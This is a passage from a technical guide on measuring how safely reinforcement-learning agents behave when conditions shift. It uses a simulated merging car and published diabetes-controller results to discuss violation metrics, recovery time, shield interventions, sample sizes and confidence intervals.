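$$\text{cancelling} = \sum_k (J_k - d), \qquad \text{hard} = \sum_k \max(0,\ J_k - d) .$$

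The adapting agent from earlier had costs of 30, 10, 5, 3 and 2, with a budget of 10 per episode. Its cancelling total is 0, which looks perfect, but its hard total is 20, all from the first episode. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, do not consider such offsetting safe in practice. This seems right, since driving carefully after a crash doesn't undo the damage.

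### Measures around a switch

None of the measures so far uses the time of the change. To see its effect, the tester lines up all the runs at the moment the context switches. Let $\tau_k$ be the step of the $k$-th switch, and let $v_t$ be 1 if step $t$ violates the limit and 0 otherwise. In his paper on adjustment speed, Tomashevskiy averages the violation rate in the first $H$ steps after each of $K$ switches:

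$$\text{early violation rate} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=\tau_k}^{\tau_k+H-1} v_t .$$

He uses the same formula on a later window to measure the rate after the agent has had time to adjust.

The result depends heavily on the window length $H$. In the earlier detection-lag example, the car violated its limit in 20% of steps during a 10-step lag and in 0.1% afterwards, with a switch every 200 steps. The measured violation rate is 20% over a 10-step window, 4.1% over 50 steps, and 1.1% over 200 steps. The tester should choose the length in advance or publish results for several lengths. The window should also end before the next switch, unlike the windows in the merging test described earlier.

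Some violations in the window would have happened without a switch. Merging gets riskier as the car approaches the end of the slip road, so a switch at that point will coincide with violations whether or not it causes them. The remedy is to run comparable merges without the switch and count violations over the same steps.

When conditions drift gradually, there is no single switch at which to align the measurements. Tomashevskiy also reports the highest violation rate in any 1,000 consecutive steps, which doesn't require a switch. However, a short burst of violations barely raises the rate over a window that long. Two violations during a 10-step lag add only 0.2 percentage points.

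**Time to recover.** A single merge gives only a string of zeros and ones, so the tester first averages over switches at each number of steps $h$ after the change:

$$\bar{v}(h) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_{\tau_k + h} .$$

The time to recover is the first $h$, at or after the worst point, at which $\bar{v}$ returns to a target and stays there for a stated number of steps. A sensible target is the rate in the same new traffic without a switch. The search starts at the worst point because a car may have a few safe steps after traffic changes, before the gaps close. Starting at the switch could count those steps as an immediate recovery. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also starts its search at the worst point, though it measures performance in general rather than violations.

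In longer runs, the tester can measure recovery separately after each switch, for example by counting the agent as recovered from the start of the first 20 consecutive steps without a violation. A shorter streak is too likely to happen by chance. If a car still violates its limit in 20% of steps, and violations are independent, any given five steps have a 33% chance of containing no violations, compared with about 1% for 20 steps.

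Some runs end before the agent recovers, and the same framework labels such an agent unrecovered. Leaving these runs out of the average recovery time would make the worst agents look better than they are. Suppose car A recovers in 20 steps after 60% of switches and never recovers after the others, while car B always takes 40 steps. An average over recoveries alone would make car A look twice as fast. The tester can avoid this by reporting the share of switches from which each car recovers within 20, 40 and 80 steps.

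Tests should report mean recovery time alongside the share of time the agent spends over its limit. An agent that exceeds its limit once for ten epochs and one that exceeds it five times for two epochs each spend the same total time over the limit, but their mean recovery times are ten and two epochs. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reports both measures, along with the reward the agent keeps during recovery. It applies them to training in a fixed environment, where a violation is a training epoch whose average cost exceeds the limit, but the pairing is also useful after conditions change.

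**Time to first violation.** This is the smallest $h$ for which $v_{\tau+h} = 1$. It ignores everything after the first violation, and many merges won't have one. A more useful summary is the share of merges still free of violations $h$ steps after the switch. It can be used to check, for instance, whether a human could take over in time. Suppose each step during the lag has an independent 20% chance of a violation, and a safety driver needs 10 steps to take control. Then about 89% of merges will contain a violation before the driver can act.

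**Adapting agents.** The tester should measure an adapting agent's violation rate while it adjusts separately from its rate after it settles. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2024) shows how an average can hide changes over time, using three hypothetical agents that earn the same average reward while conditions drift. One never gets worse, one declines slowly, and one starts high and ends lowest. A plot of violations over time would show the same kinds of differences in safety.

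*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, adds two measures that also apply to safety. One is the time an agent needs to readjust when an old condition returns. The other is the quality of its change detection, which includes the share of alarms that are correct, the share of changes it detects, and how long it takes to detect them. The detection measures help explain a slow recovery. For example, if a car detects aggressive traffic promptly but still follows too closely, its response needs improving rather than its detector.

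### Reward, distance and shield interventions

The tester also has to report how well the agent does its task, in the same conditions and over the same episodes, because a car that never leaves the slip road has a violation rate of zero by every measure above. In Coursey and colleagues' robot-arm tasks with the coffee mug, an agent trained with a method called CPPO-PID had the lowest total cost, about a sixth of an ordinary agent's. But it completed only 1% of its tasks, compared with 89% for the ordinary agent.

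Poor performance can distort the safety gap too. In the diabetes tests by Kwon and colleagues, seven of eight algorithms kept blood glucose in the target range 83–89% of the time for the patient they trained on and 74–78% of the time for new patients. The eighth, PCPO, kept it in range only 37% of the time for the training patient and 39% for new patients. PCPO was the only algorithm that did no worse on new patients, so it would rank best by the gap alone.

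An agent can also lose most of its reward without becoming safe. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened the safety constraints on one of their navigation tasks, reward fell towards zero, while the average safety cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130, more than five times the budget. In running tasks with a speed limit, however, several methods kept this average within budget and still earned high rewards.

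Reward may be hard to compare across conditions, because the safe route can be longer in one than in another. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) instead counts episodes in which the agent reaches its goal without breaking any constraint. If car A completes 95 of 100 merges, five of them with a violation, it has 90 safe completions. A car that completes only 40 merges, all without a violation, has 40. This count is a good summary, but it doesn't distinguish a car that waits without merging from one that crashes, so it can't replace the violation rate.

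**Distance from obstacles.** Average or minimum distance looks like a natural measure of safety, but it can rank agents in the wrong order. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* compares versions of a safety layer for the merging car under frequent changes of context:

| Version | Collision rate | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 17.52% | 19.36 |
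| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 27.52 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 13.78 |

The version with the fewest collisions also came closest to other vehicles. Tomashevskiy attributes this result to a trade-off between clearance and mobility, and therefore treats minimum distance as an auxiliary diagnostic. The risk at a given distance also depends on speed, since a car covers a 10 m gap in two seconds at 5 m/s but in only 0.4 seconds at 25 m/s. A following-distance limit that depends on speed is still a sound basis for counting violations. It is useful to publish the raw distance beside that count, because shrinking gaps may be a warning sign before the first collision.

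A shield that overrides unsafe actions can keep the violation rate low while the agent underneath gets much worse. Suppose a car with a shield violates its limit in 1% of steps under both seen and unseen changes, but the shield overrides the agent in 2% of steps under seen changes and 30% under unseen ones. The safety gap is zero, but the shield intervenes 15 times as often under unseen changes, so any flaw in it matters more. The tester should report the share of steps in which the shield changes the action. In simulation, it also helps to repeat the test with the shield off.

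Evaluations should count fallback actions separately from collisions. In Tomashevskiy's system, if no candidate action passes the safety check, the car takes a conservative action such as braking in its lane. Frequent braking could endanger the vehicles behind. The paper leaves detailed analysis of how often the safety layer intervenes to future work, so its 0.21% collision rate could reflect occasional corrections or very frequent ones. Reward was slightly higher with the full method than without a safety layer, which suggests the car wasn't braking constantly.

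Some interventions are evidence that prevention has already failed. Kwon and colleagues' shield gives emergency carbohydrates when blood glucose falls below 60 mg/dL, which is already below the clinical limit of 70. Evaluations should count these rescues separately from preventive changes to a dose. Preventive changes are harder to count because this shield changes the probabilities of actions instead of replacing the chosen action. One solution is to draw the shielded and unshielded actions with the same random number and count an intervention whenever they differ.

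### The absolute gap and the ratio

The safety gap subtracts one violation rate from another, but a tester could also divide them. The two calculations can rank agents differently:

| | Seen | Unseen | Absolute gap | Ratio | Extra violations in 10,000 merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Car A** | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 points | 4.0 | 30 |
| **Car B** | 10% | 13% | 3 points | 1.3 | 300 |

Car A has the larger ratio, but car B has ten times as many extra violations. As with the full grid, percentage points are the better measure of harm. The ratio is better for detecting that something has changed in car A, whose 0.3-point gap is easy to overlook. A fourfold increase in violations is worth explaining if the car will make millions of merges.

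The ratio of the unseen condition's violation rate to the seen condition's is undefined if the seen condition has no violations, and unstable if it has only one or two. It also depends on whether the tester counts failures or successes. Car A's failure rate rises fourfold, from 0.1% to 0.4%, while car B's rises 1.3-fold, from 10% to 13%, so car A looks worse. But car A's share of safe merges falls from 99.9% to 99.6%, a relative drop of 0.3%, while car B's falls from 90% to 87%, a relative drop of 3.3%, so by this measure car B looks worse. Each car's absolute gap is the same size whether the tester counts failures or successes.

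Tomashevskiy compared a fixed context with one that had a 50% chance of changing between episodes. For an agent trained with DQN, a standard learning algorithm, the collision rate rose from 5.55% to 19.12% without the safety layer and from 0.21% to 0.95% with it. These are increases of 13.6 and 0.7 percentage points. The layer prevented about 95% of collisions in the changing condition, but the collision rate rose by a factor of 4.5 with the layer and 3.4 without it, so a reader who saw only these ratios might wrongly conclude that the layer made the car less able to cope with change.

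### A model results table

The table below shows invented results for the merging car. Each merge lasts 40 steps, and in the changing conditions the context switches once, at step 10. Each row covers four contexts or four types of switch, with the same number of merges in each. The budget is still an average of one violating step per merge.

| Condition | Violating steps | Merges with a violation | Mean cost in worst tenth of merges | Worst context (violating steps) | Violating steps, 10 steps after switch | Steps to recover | Shield interventions (fallbacks), share of steps | Merges completed (safely) |
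|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, seen values | 0.5% | 5% | 2.0 | 0.9% | 0.8%* | – | 1% (0.1%) | 97% (93%) |
| Changing, seen | 2% | 16% | 6.5 | 4% | 5% | 5 | 3% (0.3%) | 95% (81%) |
| Fixed, unseen values | 3% | 20% | 9.0 | 6% | 4%* | – | 6% (1%) | 90% (73%) |
| Changing, unseen | 7% | 35% | 16.0 | 18% | 19% | 12 | 15% (4%) | 88% (58%) |

*The same ten steps, without a switch.

The safety gap is 7 − 2 = 5 percentage points, and the ratio is 7 / 2 = 3.5. Multiplying the first column by 40 gives an average of 0.8 violating steps per merge under seen changes, which is within the budget, and 2.8 under unseen changes, which exceeds it. Even under seen changes, the worst tenth of merges average 6.5 violating steps, so a designer who cares about individual merges should not be satisfied with that result either.

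The two fixed rows show that unseen values add 2.5 points to the gap even when the context doesn't change. The other 2.5 points appear only when the values are unseen and the context also switches. The switch column shows that, under unseen changes, the ten steps after the switch account for 1.9 of the 2.8 violating steps per merge (about 68%), although they make up only a quarter of the merge. The violation rate in those ten steps is 19%, compared with 4% in the same steps without a switch.

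The car still completes 88% of merges under unseen changes, so it is attempting the task, but only 58% of merges are both complete and free of violations. The 7% rate remains even though the shield intervenes five times as often as it does under seen changes. One type of switch reaches 18%, and the designers should examine it first, after checking how many merges, contexts and trained agents produced that figure, and its confidence interval.

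## How many contexts, trained agents and episodes are needed

Each row of that table covers only four contexts or four types of switch. With 1,000 merges for each type, the tester would know very precisely how the car handles those four but little about how it would handle a fifth. Training also involves chance, so a second car trained by the same method may drive differently from the first. Testers need enough independent contexts to support a claim about new contexts and enough independently trained agents to support a claim about a training method, and running more episodes can't make up for having too few of either.

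### When no context fails

Suppose the tester draws $n$ new contexts at random, runs 20 merges in each, and counts a context as a failure if the car breaks its limit in any of the 20. If a share $p$ of all contexts would fail in this sense, the probability that none of the $n$ does is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any $p$ that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest share that remains solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

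$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

| Contexts tested, with no failures | Share of contexts that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A car that passes in all ten tested contexts could therefore still fail in a quarter of all contexts. If it fails in one of the ten, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 26% to 39%. A tester who wants to allow for one failure and still claim a limit of 5% needs 93 contexts instead of 59. The tester should fix the number of contexts in advance, because adding contexts until the result looks good makes the stated confidence wrong.

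Doctors have long used a shortcut for the same calculation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend $3/n$ as the highest plausible risk of a complication that a surgeon has not seen in $n$ patients, when $n$ is above 30. For 59 contexts, this shortcut gives 5.1%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arrives at the same figure of 299 for tests of harmful outputs from language models. Kaur also gives a formula for how well a clean result separates two failure rates. By that formula, 299 clean trials shift the odds between a 1% rate and a 0.5% rate by a factor of only about 4.5, and a tenfold shift takes 458. A clean result distinguishes rarer failure rates even less well, and 520 clean trials hardly change the odds between 0.1% and 0.05%.

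The number of episodes still matters for judging each context. If the car breaks its limit in 5% of merges in some context, there is a 36% chance that 20 merges there will show no violations. The bound covers only contexts that would fail the 20-merge check, so a tester who worries about lower violation rates needs to run more merges in every context.

### Drawing the contexts at random

The derivation assumes that the tester drew the contexts independently and at random from the population the claim is about. Kaur treats this as a separate requirement from sample size, and running more trials does not make up for failing to meet it.

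If a designer picks ten contexts by hand, the 26% no longer applies. If those contexts were the easiest to simulate, the true share could be far higher. If they were the ones that worried the designer most, a clean result is reassuring, but it can't be converted into a percentage. It seems sensible to use both a random draw for the estimate and a hand-picked list of worrying cases that the tester reports separately.

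The tester also needs to define the population of contexts. The bound refers to a share of the list if the tester gives every listed context the same chance, and to a share of driving if the tester draws contexts as often as they occur on real roads. For example, black ice might be one of 60 contexts on the list but occur in only one of every 5,000 merges.

Contexts that share a setting may provide less evidence than the same number of contexts with different settings. The density split described earlier has 12 test contexts, all at 50 vehicles per km. They cover every combination of driver type and road surface on the list, so no listed context at that density is left untested. But a claim about traffic denser than the training range would rest on a single density.

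When conditions change during the test, the unit to count is the whole schedule of changes. A hundred merges in which traffic jumps from 20 to 40 at step 10 test one schedule a hundred times. For an adapting agent that keeps its memory between contexts, a whole pass through the sequence of contexts is one observation, because what happens in the fifth context depends on the first four. This is another reason to restore the agent before each context if the claim is about first encounters.

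### What 1,000 merges are worth

Merges in the same context tend to resemble each other. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between contexts:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}} .$$

For example, $\rho$ is 0.2 if the car breaks its limit in a third of merges in half of the contexts and never in the other half.

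With $m$ merges in each context, the variance of the measured violation rate is larger than it would be for independent merges by a factor called the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho .$$

For ten contexts with 100 merges each and $\rho = 0.2$, the design effect is $1 + 99 \times 0.2 = 20.8$, so the 1,000 merges provide about as much information as $1000 / 20.8 \approx 48$ independent ones. In the example, the car's overall rate is about 17%. A tester who treats the merges as independent would report a margin of error of ±2.3 percentage points, but the correct margin is at least ±10.5.

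| Contexts | Merges in each | Total merges | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 2.8 | 36 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20.8 | 48 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 200.8 | 49.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.8 | 357 |

A single context here can't be worth more than $1/\rho = 5$ independent merges, so ten contexts can't be worth more than 50. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same ceiling for people's ratings of chatbots. One context needs 16 merges to be worth four independent ones, and would need infinitely many to be worth five. Spreading the same 1,000 merges over 100 contexts instead of 10 gives more than seven times as much information.

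A correlation of 0.2 would be high for a cluster-randomised study, since *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most between 0 and 0.20. But a car that is safe in most contexts and dangerous in a few can easily exceed it. The car in the earlier list of measures broke its limit in all ten merges of one context and in none of the other 90, so its $\rho$ is 1 and its 100 merges give only as much information as ten independent ones. Small correlations also matter when clusters are large. According to *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a correlation of 0.01 with 1,000 observations per cluster makes the true standard error 3.3 times the one calculated by treating the observations as independent.

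With the 48 as the sample size, the zero-failure formula would give a limit of 6% for merges rather than contexts, and even that limit would be unreliable. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) stresses that the effective sample size is an approximation about variance and can't simply replace the sample size in a guarantee. The effective sample size also depends on what is being estimated. In one of that paper's experiments, the same 1,000 rows of data were worth about 217 independent ones for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. If no merge contains a violation, $\rho$ can't be estimated from the data at all.

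### How many agents to train

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent to one laboratory rat and the algorithm to the subspecies. Two agents trained with the same algorithm differ because they start with different random parameters and see different data. A company that will deploy one trained driving agent can test that agent alone. If it plans to retrain the agent every month, or publicly claims that its training method produces safe agents, it has to test several agents trained with that method.

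The zero-failure bound also applies to agents, so after ten safe cars, the chance that the next one is unsafe could still be as high as 26%. When Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on a small navigation task, about 5% of the agents did very badly. Ten training runs will produce no such agent about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.6$), and the algorithm will then look better and more consistent than it is. About 20 runs were enough to show the variation and 30 to estimate the average. In another task, a few agents learned to jump off a cliff immediately in every episode.

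Much current practice goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). Most papers on a benchmark of 26 Atari games had trained three or five agents per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained 100 for each of five algorithms, then drew small subsets to see how much the published figures could have varied. They varied enough that the published figures had probably ranked two of the algorithms in the wrong order. Reliable comparisons of median scores needed 50 to 100 runs, more than most projects can manage. On Procgen, the benchmark with held-out levels, several published improvements were only 50–70% likely to be improvements.

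They recommended reporting intervals instead of single numbers, and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Intervals are good advice for any test, but the interquartile mean is a poor choice for safety because the dangerous agents are in the worst quarter. Patterson and colleagues object to it on similar grounds when the runs come from a single environment, though they find it useful across a collection of very easy and very hard games.

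Later work has mostly confirmed the problem, and some of it now covers safety costs. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on eight simulated robot tasks and measured how the 95% confidence interval narrowed as they added seeds. Averaged over reward and cost, the margin of error was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with 20 seeds. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three agents happened to get similar results, so a tester who stopped at three would have had no warning that results varied more than that.

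For comparing two methods, the number of agents depends on the size of the difference. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between agents and $\Delta$ is the true difference, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level is

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2 (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2} \quad \text{agents per method.}$$

*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a guide to refining trained models with reinforcement learning, reports a standard deviation of about five percentage points. With that much variation, detecting a five-point difference between methods takes 16 seeds per method, a three-point difference takes 44, and a two-point difference takes 99. The guide adds that almost nobody runs a hundred seeds.

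Contexts and agents don't substitute for each other. Testing five cars in ten contexts gives 50 combinations, but still only ten contexts and five cars. Suppose violation rates have a standard deviation of 6 points between contexts and 4 points between agents, while single merges vary by 30 points. If every agent faces every context and the differences between agents are the same everywhere, the standard error of the average is

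$$\sqrt{\frac{6^2}{C} + \frac{4^2}{A} + \frac{30^2}{C A M}} \ \text{ points,}$$

for $C$ contexts, $A$ agents and $M$ merges per combination.

| Contexts | Agents | Merges per combination | Total merges | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 200 | 10,000 | 2.6 |
| 40 | 5 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 20 | 1 | 800 | 1.7 |

Running ten times as many merges barely helps, while the last design does much better than the first with fewer merges. The last design also needs the most computation, because training 15 more cars takes far more than running a few thousand merges. In a simulator, adding contexts is usually the improvement that needs less computation.

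### Confidence intervals

To calculate an interval, a tester can use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. For ten contexts and five agents, the steps are:

1. Draw ten contexts from the ten with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw five agents from the five in the same way.
3. Take all the merges for every drawn combination and calculate the violation rate.
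4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Resampling individual merges instead would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions rather than their paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small.

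The bootstrap of Agarwal and colleagues resamples the training runs within each task but keeps the tasks fixed. That suits a benchmark that always uses the same 26 games. A tester who uses it to support a claim about new contexts leaves out most of the uncertainty that matters, because the contexts are not resampled.

The bootstrap is unreliable with very few agents. Agarwal and colleagues found its intervals sound from about ten runs but too narrow with three. It also fails when no violations are observed, because every resample then has a rate of zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), which trained 50 agents per method, bootstraps its averages but uses a different formula for yes-or-no outcomes. When none of the 50 agents shows an outcome, that formula gives an interval of 0–7.1%.

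Many papers print a standard deviation after the "±", and readers often take it for a confidence interval. The standard deviation describes how much agents differ, and it settles at a fixed value as the number of agents grows. A confidence interval describes how well the tester knows the average, and it shrinks towards zero. For $n$ agents with average $\bar{v}$ and standard deviation $s$, the standard interval is

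$$\bar{v} \pm t \, \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} ,$$

where Patterson and colleagues give $t = 4.303$ for three agents and $2.262$ for ten.

Suppose three cars have violation rates of 2%, 4% and 9%. The average is 5%, with a confidence interval of ±9 points, which includes 10%. (The interval's lower end is below zero, a sign that the formula's assumption of a bell-shaped distribution fits badly.) Reporting the standard deviation instead, as "5% ± 3.6", would appear to rule out 10%. With ten cars and the same standard deviation, the confidence interval would be ±2.6 points, narrower than the standard deviation. A buyer who will receive one car may care more about the spread than the average. Patterson and colleagues suggest reporting the spread as a tolerance interval, a range that contains, say, 90% of all agents the method would produce, with a stated confidence.

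### Comparing methods on the same schedules

Testing every method on one list of changes is fair, as explained earlier, and it also makes the comparison much more precise. Here are two cars' violation rates on the same five schedules:

| Schedule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Car A** | 2% | 5% | 9% | 14% | 20% | 10% |
| **Car B** | 1% | 3% | 8% | 11% | 17% | 8% |
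| **Difference (points)** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

A tester who compares the two averages as if they came from separate tests gets a difference of 2 ± 9.9 points, which is too uncertain to show that either car is better. Most of that uncertainty comes from schedules varying in difficulty. Schedule 5, for example, is hard for both cars. Taking the difference between the cars within each schedule removes this variation and narrows the interval to 2 ± 1.2 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports a similar gain for language models, where controlled comparisons on the same questions could detect differences several times smaller. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the paired differences and their standard errors whenever a report compares models.

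The tester should also calculate the safety gap for each agent and then average the gaps, because the same trained agents face both the seen and the unseen conditions. Researchers can pair training runs too, as *Temporal-Causal Inference* does by starting run $i$ of every method from the same random state. This probably helps less, because two methods soon take different actions and their training data diverge.

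Pairing removes the shared difficulty of the schedules, but the claim is still based on only five schedules. Small samples like this also weaken the two driving studies mentioned earlier.

### Searching for rare failures

Random testing becomes impractical when failures are very rare. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand, using just under 300,000 episodes, after which it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the training took.

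The researchers instead searched for starting positions where a fall was likely. Agents from earlier in training fall much more often, so the researchers used records of those agents' episodes to train a network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting position. The search drew many starting positions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. In the median case it found a fall in 33 episodes, about 3,100 times faster than random testing. For a simulated racing car, where failure meant hitting a wall, it was 198 times faster.

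The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to how its predecessors failed. A simpler search replayed only the starting positions that had caused failures during training. It was often quick, but in one case it found no failures because the agent had learned to handle those positions.

One fall in 33 episodes looks like a failure rate of 3%, thousands of times too high. The search picks dangerous situations on purpose, so its raw count measures how good the search is as well as how bad the agent is. To recover the rate, the tester weights each failure by how much more or less often its situation occurs in ordinary operation than in the search:

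$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, c_i ,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, $P(x_i)$ is the ordinary probability of its starting situation, and $Q(x_i)$ is the probability under the search.

Suppose lorries block the view in 1% of ordinary merges, and the search raises this to 50%. In 1,000 merges the car fails 50 times with lorries and once without:

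| | Ordinary share | Share in search | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lorries** | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 50 | 1.00 |
| **No lorries** | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 1 | 1.98 |

The raw rate is 5.1%, but the weighted rate is $2.98/1000$, or about 0.3%. Two-thirds of that estimate comes from a single failure in the situation that the search rated as safe. If that merge had succeeded, the estimate would have been 0.1%. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underestimates the risk in some situations, the estimate becomes erratic and will often be too low.

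In experiments, the weighting reduced the number of episodes needed from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid and from 11,000 to 750 for the racing car, when estimating the true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. The search also helped to choose between agents. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid had never fallen, so the test could not rank them.

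All of these searches stayed within the distribution of starting situations that the agents had trained on. In a held-out context, the conditions are also unfamiliar to the predictor, and the records of earlier agents may lead it to select the wrong situations to test. Computing the weights also requires the ordinary frequency of each situation, which is known exactly in a simulator but usually has to be guessed for a real road. If a search finds no failures, the zero-failure bound doesn't apply to its episodes, because the tester didn't draw them at random.

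A tester can use both methods by running the search on validation contexts, where designers are free to fix what it finds, and reserving a random sample of test contexts to estimate the violation rate.

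## What published tests have found

Most of the published results below come from tests in new conditions that stay fixed, or in changing conditions that the agent has met before. The most complete results on new conditions come from simulated diabetes patients, and the most complete results on changing conditions come from simulated robots that lose and regain their legs. There is much less evidence on conditions that are both new and changing.

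### Eight algorithms on new patients

Kwon and colleagues built a diabetes simulator with 30 virtual patients, divided equally into children, adolescents and adults. Each can have type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, or type 2 without a pump. For each of the nine combinations of age group and diabetes type, the researchers trained eight safe learning algorithms on a single patient, using three random seeds each, for a total of 216 trained agents. They then tested the agents on the other nine patients in the same age group, without further training.

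The main measure is time in range, the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. A second measure, the risk index, also depends on how far glucose strays. For a glucose level $G$, the risk is

$$r = 10\,\big[1.509\,\big((\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\big)\big]^2 ,$$

and the index is its average over the test. The risk is about 7.7 at both ends of the range. Another 20 mg/dL out, it is 22.5 on the low side and only 11.6 on the high side, because low glucose is the more acute danger.

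The safety targets were a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Change (points) | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
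| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

PCPO never learned the task. The other seven algorithms all met both targets with the training patient and missed both with new patients. If any time outside the range counts as a violation, their average violation rate rose from 14.2% to 24.6%. This safety gap of 10.4 percentage points means about two and a half more hours a day outside the range.

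The direction of this result is more certain than its size, because the paper's breakdown of the new-patient results by diabetes type doesn't quite agree with its overall figures. Averaged over the three types, the breakdown gives the seven algorithms 76.8% time in range instead of 75.4%, which reduces the gap to 9.0 points. In the breakdown, CPO (constrained policy optimization) meets both targets for new type 1 patients and for new type 2 patients who have a pump, and misses them only for patients without a pump.

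Some of the gap may also arise because the test patients are harder to treat. The training patient was always number 1 in the age group, and if that patient is easy to treat, any agent would do worse with the others. Swapping the training and test patients, as described earlier for traffic densities, would help show whether this is so, and is easy to do in the simulator.

Training on one patient is also an extreme choice. Kwon and colleagues trained on one because patient data are scarce in practice, but this gives the agent no chance to learn that patients differ. The gap would probably be smaller with 20 training patients.

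The test covers 27 new bodies rather than 81, because the three diabetes types use the same 30 bodies with adjusted settings. The published figures are averages over patients, so they don't show whether every patient lost about two and a half hours a day or a few lost far more.

### A longer test with the same physiology

Test episodes were also longer than training episodes, lasting seven simulated days instead of one, so small errors had more time to build up. But according to an appendix, the results for training patients also cover seven days. If the comparison above uses those runs, the longer test can't explain the difference between the two groups. It may have made both results worse, but the paper doesn't compare one day with seven for the same patient.

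A patient's settings, such as insulin sensitivity and absorption speed, stay fixed all week. The simulator does add a daily cycle in glucose production that peaks in the early morning, along with random fluctuations and slow drift in the glucose sensor, and it generates a new meal schedule for each episode. But the agent encountered all these kinds of variation in training, and it receives the time of day as an input.

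The new patients are therefore unseen contexts that stay fixed, with some familiar variation on top.

### How much the shield recovered

Kwon and colleagues then added the predictive shield described earlier. The shield's forecasting model combines a set of learned glucose responses, and it fits the weight of each response to the patient's recent data. This lets the shield adapt to a new patient even though the agent is no longer learning.

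The paper's abstract highlights gains in time in range of 13–14 points. Only two algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lag, gained that much, and only for type 2 patients with a pump:

| Diabetes type | Average gain over eight algorithms | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 4.5 points | −0.2 | 8.1 |
| Type 2 with pump | 7.8 points | 2.0 | 14.2 |
| Type 2 without pump | 4.4 points | 0.7 | 11.8 |

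The paper's reported average gain for type 1 is 6.08 points. This is close to the table's average without CUP and PCPO, the two algorithms that did slightly worse with the shield.

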